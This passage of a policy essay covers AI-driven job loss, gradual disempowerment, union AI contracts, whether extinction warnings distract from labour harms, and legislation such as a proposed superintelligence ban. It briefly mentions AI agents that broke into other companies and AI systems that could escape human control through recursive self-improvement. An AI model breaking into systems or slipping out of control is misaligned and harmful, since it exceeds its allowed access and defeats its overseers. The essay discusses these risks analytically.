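Both companies' concern is more credible because a slowdown could cost them money, though it could also protect them from competitors who are catching up. Amodei's warning has the advantage of a deadline, since the year it covers ends in September 2027. But a takeover of the internet could be catastrophic without being existential, and if it doesn't happen, people will disagree about whether the safeguards prevented it.

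### How losing work could mean losing control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) describes job loss and catastrophe as stages of one process rather than as rivals for attention. It argues that humanity could lose control without any AI system rebelling.

Their starting point is that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a president who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. AI could remove these needs one at a time. The argument runs roughly as follows:

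1. AI does most work better and more cheaply than people, so competition pushes firms and governments to replace them.
2. Wages shrink, and governments live increasingly on taxes from AI profits.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them.
4. People fail to use votes, property or law to keep their influence.
5. The loss becomes permanent, and people may eventually be unable to get the land, energy and food they need.

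The argument requires AI and robots that can do nearly everything, because a government that still depended on a third of its people would have good reason to keep at least that third content. The evidence on jobs does not yet show replacement on anything like that scale. But healthy wages today are only weak evidence against the argument. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and collapse before machines have taken over every task.

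If wages did collapse, governments would almost automatically come to depend far more on taxes from companies. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare income from AI to income from oil. A government that lives on oil gains little by educating its citizens, because it can pay for its army and palaces without them. Many such countries have poor populations and autocratic rulers, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse, since oil runs out and still needs some workers.

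Drago and Laine's own examples show that neglect is not inevitable. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain such differences by whether rulers faced a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would survive AI surveillance and armed drones.

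Pensioners are another problem for the argument. Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, though most of them no longer work and the army doesn't need them. Retired people vote, and younger workers expect to retire one day. This suggests that governments can keep serving people whose labor they don't need, at least while other people's labor still matters.

### Could votes, ownership or law protect people?

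The most questionable step is the assumption that people would fail to protect themselves. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios depict a society sliding toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so they might organize against AI long before it replaces them. But Jedlička cautions that such opposition could itself cause serious conflict.

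Voting is the obvious defense, but no country has yet tested whether democracy survives when the government needs almost none of its citizens. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and its citizens have benefited enormously from the discovery. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with relatively strong democracies did not. However, oil provides only about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue, so the government still needs taxpayers.

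Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue but lose their influence over what governments do. AI companies would have money for lobbying, politicians would rely on AI for advice, and an automated police force could stop protests before they grew. Paying everyone an income from AI taxes would solve the immediate problem of poverty, but it would also leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

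Ownership might help with that. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, which at a 3 percent return would yield $9,000 a year each. People who own shares in AI companies receive income whether or not anyone needs their work. The shares would have to be hard to sell or confiscate, and owners could still lose power. Kulveit and colleagues mention Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats lost power to industrialists despite starting out rich.

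Votes and ownership both depend on laws that someone must enforce. A constitutional right to a share of AI profits would be worth little if a few people, rather than elected governments, controlled the automated police and courts. As with strikes, the best time to win these protections is therefore while employers and governments still need human labor. The disempowerment argument is plausible as a warning, but it doesn't show that people will wait until it is too late.

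Even if they did wait, extinction would not necessarily follow. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people are comfortable but have little influence, and a worse one in which AI-run businesses outbid them for necessities. Either would count as existential if humanity permanently lost control over its future. Drago and Laine most fear a slightly different outcome, in which a small group of people might remain in charge while everyone else became poor. When a reader on the forum LessWrong complained that *The Intelligence Curse* left out extinction, the reply was that its case for safety work needed only "merely catastrophic risks".

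### Technologists who reject both fears

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI would cause neither mass unemployment nor extinction. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, took a similar view on X in August 2025, writing that leading models were performing at similar levels, with none pulling far ahead to reach superintelligence, and that predictions of mass job loss were overhyped.

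The optimists' best argument is that, for two centuries, growing demand and new kinds of work have made up for the jobs that machines took over. Andreessen thinks that people who expect AI to end this pattern wrongly assume there is a fixed amount of work to do. He adds that the owners of AI will make the most money by selling it to everyone, so its benefits should spread. The employment record so far supports the optimists. On extinction, Andreessen argues that AI has no evolved drive to survive or dominate.

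The main reply is that earlier machines took over only some tasks, so people could move into others. If AI can also do the new tasks, firms will meet extra demand by running more AI. People might still find work if computing power were scarce and AI's owners saved it for the most valuable jobs, but the remaining work might not pay enough to live on.

Selling to everyone also requires everyone to have money. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a short essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, discusses Andreessen's carmaker argument alongside the worry that rulers will neglect people who contribute little to the economy. If wages disappear, customers will need shares or public payments to buy what AI produces, and whether they get them will depend on politics. AI's lack of an evolved survival drive isn't very reassuring either, since the agents that broke into other companies in July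 did so without one.

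## What have unions won, and do the two agendas compete or align?

The Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The writers had leverage because the studios could not make scripted shows without them, and AI may later take that kind of leverage away. The contract that ended the strike is probably the best available test of how much bargaining can achieve.

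### The Writers Guild contracts of 2023 and 2026

The contract's central rule on AI is that software is not a writer. Nothing AI produces can be "literary material", the contract's term for writing that earns pay and credit. According to the Writers Guild of America West, a writer may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require it. The company must also tell a writer if any material it gives them contains AI output.

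Suppose, using invented figures, that the minimum fee is $100,000 for a first screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. A studio gets a draft from a chatbot for almost nothing and asks a writer to fix it. If the draft counted as a script, she would be its second writer and the studio would owe her $40,000. But the contract counts only a writer's work as a script, so she is the first writer and the studio owes her $100,000. Without the disclosure rule, she might not know where the draft came from and so couldn't claim the higher fee.

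The studio can't call the draft source material either, as it could with a novel. That affects writers' credits, which in turn affect residuals, the payments writers receive when a show is reused. Before 2026, a television writer who worked from source material could lose about a third of the fixed residual. For a one-hour episode on a large streaming service, WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* lists a first-year payment of $23,216 under the old rule, compared with the full residual of $33,514. The rule on AI drafts covers only text that nobody has published or exploited, so a studio that first published an AI-written novel might be able to get around it.

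None of this bans studios from using AI. They can use it to generate ideas or to write drafts that they never show to a writer. The rule on fees stops studios from saving money by having AI write the first draft, but only if they then need a person to improve it. If AI could write a filmable script alone, the studio would have no writer to pay. The studio might struggle to own the script, because American courts have refused copyright to works without a human author, but that obstacle comes from copyright law, not the union.

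In 2023 the two sides also left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts. The guild reserved the right to argue that the contract or other law already prohibits it. Under the 2026 contract, a company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the guild in writing. The guild can then request a discussion of the license, including any payment to writers, according to the WGA's summary. The summary mentions no guaranteed payment or right to veto the license. The guild has continued the argument in court, and in October 2026 it supported The New York Times in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI.

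This was a modest gain for a union that had struck for nearly five months over the previous contract. The guild's main concern in 2026 was its health fund, which was under strain from rising medical costs and a shrinking number of jobs. It accepted a four-year contract in exchange for a projected $280 million in new money from the companies. The AI terms therefore run until 1 May 2030, and Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs ends that same month.

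### Actors, dockworkers, drivers and nurses

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, concentrated on consent. Since its 2023 strike, studios have needed an actor's permission to make a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of the actor's voice or likeness, and have had to describe how they will use it. When a studio uses the replica for a scene in a production that has hired the actor, it pays the actor for the days they would have worked. The union's 2025 video game contract, which followed a strike of almost eleven months, lets performers suspend their consent during a future strike, so they can stop companies from using their replicated voices to produce new dialogue.

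Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have stronger terms, probably because a short strike can hold up much of the country's trade. They went on strike for three days in October 2024. Their six-year contract bars fully automated equipment from the ports and requires employers to agree on staffing with the union before bringing in semi-automated machinery.

Other unions have turned to legislators. In 2025 the Teamsters, who represent truck and delivery drivers, backed a Massachusetts bill to require a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles, which PYMNTS noted would effectively block fully driverless services. California's governor had vetoed similar measures for heavy trucks in 2023 and 2024. The Oregon Nurses Association had more success. Oregon legislators passed a bill it supported that prohibits AI from using the title "nurse", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. But a hospital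 can still give part of a nurse's work to an AI system with a different title.

Contracts can settle who has to consent, what a studio pays and how many people work at a terminal, but they bind only the employers who sign them. About nine in ten American employees have no union contract, and graduates who can't find work have no employer to bargain with. The company that builds the AI usually isn't the employer, so even a longer strike by the Writers Guild could not have stopped OpenAI from training a more capable model.

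Some union leaders want national action on AI. In April 2026 Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), appeared on Capitol Hill with Senator Bernie Sanders and the heads of several other unions. According to the AFT, she asked, "Why should we be doing this contract by contract," when the issue was national. If unions need Congress to act, they might have to compete for its time with people worried about extinction.

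### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru are among the best-known critics of warnings that AI could cause human extinction. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments for six months. Bender, Gebru and two colleagues replied that the letter dealt with imaginary dangers and ignored harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power.

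They also thought such warnings helped the companies. Investors may pay more for shares in a company if they think its technology could end the world than if they think it only completes text, and politicians who believe the warnings will ask the technology's makers how to control it. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps to sell it.

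By autumn 2026, the journalist Brian Merchant thought the companies' story of extinction risk was pushing aside President Trump's story of AI as a source of national power. He argued in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026) that this left Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". He also noted that the computer scientist John McCarthy had admitted inventing the term "artificial intelligence" to raise money for a 1956 summer study.

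Sanders has faced the same criticism from the left. In July, a writer in The Nation (2026) accused him of responding to stories from the industry that "distract from the real material effects" of AI, and contrasted him with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The two differ less in their legislation, since they had jointly announced a bill to halt data center construction four months earlier.

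The argument about profit is plausible, but a company can profit from a warning whether or not it is true. Profit also poorly explains why some people give these warnings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

Exaggeration may hurt workers in another way. According to LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse*, companies use the threat of replacement to make workers accept lower pay and harder work, and some companies that claimed to have replaced people later quietly rehired them. If this is right, the most damaging exaggerations are about jobs rather than extinction. A union that tells its members AI is about to replace them may make the employer's threat more believable.

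It is easier to test whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most American and 1,500 British. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

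As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. If attention were fixed, these ratings should have fallen. In the third experiment, every group rated AI as more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

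One result did suggest a distraction effect. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this result. It was most likely due to chance, given that Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses.

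The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job loss. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went further and said the distraction claim "simply is not true". People can worry more about one harm without worrying less about another, but the unions and ethics scholars were mostly complaining about competition for limited resources, such as seats at a summit and time for committee hearings. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure grants, legislative time or press coverage. They also recorded answers soon after a single reading, and three years of news may have a different effect.

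California offers one real case, though it can be read either way. In autumn 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes and to report serious incidents. Two weeks later he vetoed a union-sponsored bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. Someone who thinks existential risk distracts from labor issues could say that the first law let him appear strict on AI while asking little of employers. But he objected that the second bill was too broad, and he might well have vetoed it even without the first law. In Washington the two agendas have had less to compete over, because Congress has passed very little on either subject.

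Campaigners against catastrophic AI risk may need the labor agenda. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't feel the story is about them. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about nearer harms such as disrupted employment. Raising concern in a message test is much easier than getting someone to a rally, but the result suggests that campaigners for a pause on frontier AI should talk about jobs.

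### Unions and politicians who take up both

Weingarten has come closest to joining the two agendas from the union side. On 1 December 2026, in *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (Weingarten, 2026), she called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that pose "potentially catastrophic or existential risks" until independent experts have verified that enforceable safeguards are in place. She also wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities and could escape human control.

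That differs sharply from the 2023 letter, in which the AFL-CIO and other signatories called existential risks "remote". But Weingarten made the call as president of one affiliate, and it does not commit the federation. She also complained that AI companies had too little regard for workers' economic security and described the companies' debts as an "existential threat" to her members' retirement savings, though there she clearly meant a financial crash, not human extinction.

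Her union also works with the companies she wants to restrain. In July 2025 the AFT announced a National Academy for AI Instruction, backed by $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, to train teachers to use AI. Critics could call this a conflict of interest. Weingarten responds that she is not asking anyone to abandon AI or to stop working with companies that accept binding safeguards. The union now demands independently certified commitments on privacy and safety from companies that want to sell to schools. It can consistently work with AI companies and try to restrain them if the systems in classrooms are not the dangerous ones. That distinction may be hard to maintain, because the same companies build both, and money from classroom products could help pay for frontier research.

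In Congress, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a stricter bill on 23 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Companies would submit plans before developing a system and would need approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, describes penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for firms.

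The September announcement was about control, weapons and extinction, and did not mention jobs, but the ban could protect many of them. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Such a system could presumably do most office work, so a country that managed to enforce the ban would also avoid the most extreme job losses. The ban would not prevent milder losses, because an AI system can be good at bookkeeping and customer service without matching people at nearly everything.

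It is unclear whether any union endorses the bill. Sanders's office named no endorsers when it announced the plan on 3 September. The supporters mentioned in ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) are experts, including employees of AI companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Even some safety campaigners have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the two lawmakers but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress of the time.

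Sanders had combined the subjects more openly before. Gizmodo reported that the data center bill he and Ocasio-Cortez announced in March would halt construction until Congress required government approval of AI systems before release and passed policies to prevent job displacement. In June he proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to create a public wealth fund, which is one possible defense against gradual disempowerment.

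In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), the socialist writer Leigh Phillips tries to persuade others on the left that Sanders is right to worry. Phillips accepts that technology companies exaggerate, and that earlier predictions of doom, from overpopulation to the millennium bug, did not come true. But earlier false alarms do not rule out a real danger. Phillips points to people who gain nothing from AI hype, such as the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, who has warned that AI could endanger banks. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the whole subject is marketing. It supports concern about catastrophic risk more than existential risk, because a collapse of the banking system would be terrible but survivable. Phillips concedes that a reader need not find extinction especially plausible to accept the argument.

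Republicans are divided too. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has sponsored bills on both subjects, each with a Democrat. A September 2025 bill would require developers to submit advanced systems for government testing, including for the risk of losing control of them. A November 2025 bill would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor. The reports would help determine how much of the fall in young people's hiring is due to AI, though companies would have to judge the cause of each layoff themselves.

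### Policies that help both sides and policies that divide them

Unions and safety groups cooperate most easily when they want to stop something. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block states from regulating AI for ten years. The AFL-CIO and dozens of unions, from the electrical workers to the NFL Players Association, wrote to the Senate to object. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also opposed the plan. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. The plan threatened state laws on hiring software, which mattered to unions, and on frontier AI, which mattered to safety groups.

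The alliance continued in 2026, when more than 40 organizations wrote to Congress asking it to put workers at the center of AI legislation and leave states free to go further. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists the AFL-CIO, the AFT and the Writers Guild of America West among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter Gebru and Bender had attacked three years earlier, signed in May. The letter is about discrimination, privacy and livelihoods and does not mention extinction, so the institute was supporting the unions' agenda without asking them to adopt its own.

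Whistleblower protection would also help both sides. A nurse who thinks her hospital's diagnostic software is dangerous and an engineer who thinks his company has lost control of a model both need to be able to speak up without losing their jobs. Independent testing before release could serve both sides if testers checked for discrimination and faulty surveillance as well as whether a model could help someone build weapons. But a testing agency with a small staff would have to choose among these risks, which would revive the dispute over priorities.

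Other policies help one agenda but not the other. Making AI companies pay to train on scripts would help writers a lot but would hardly slow a company with billions to spend. Securing the files that contain a frontier model could prevent a disaster but would not change anyone's working conditions. People can support both kinds of policy, but the two compete for legislators' time.

A pause on frontier AI divides the unions, because electricians and pipefitters build the data centers. Strict licensing could also cause trouble if only a handful of companies could afford to comply. Regulators would have fewer systems to watch, but employers and workers would depend on fewer suppliers, which is the concentration of power that the unions complained about in 2023.

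The hardest conflict may be over a federal law that is strict about catastrophe and weak on everything else. In June 2026 Weingarten and Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants' union, gave a "hard no" to a federal framework that would override state AI laws, according to AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. If a version of that framework included compulsory testing and a power to block dangerous models, someone who cares only about extinction might accept losing state laws on hiring and surveillance to get it. A union, however, would be giving up protections its members already have in return for protection against a risk that many of them consider unlikely.
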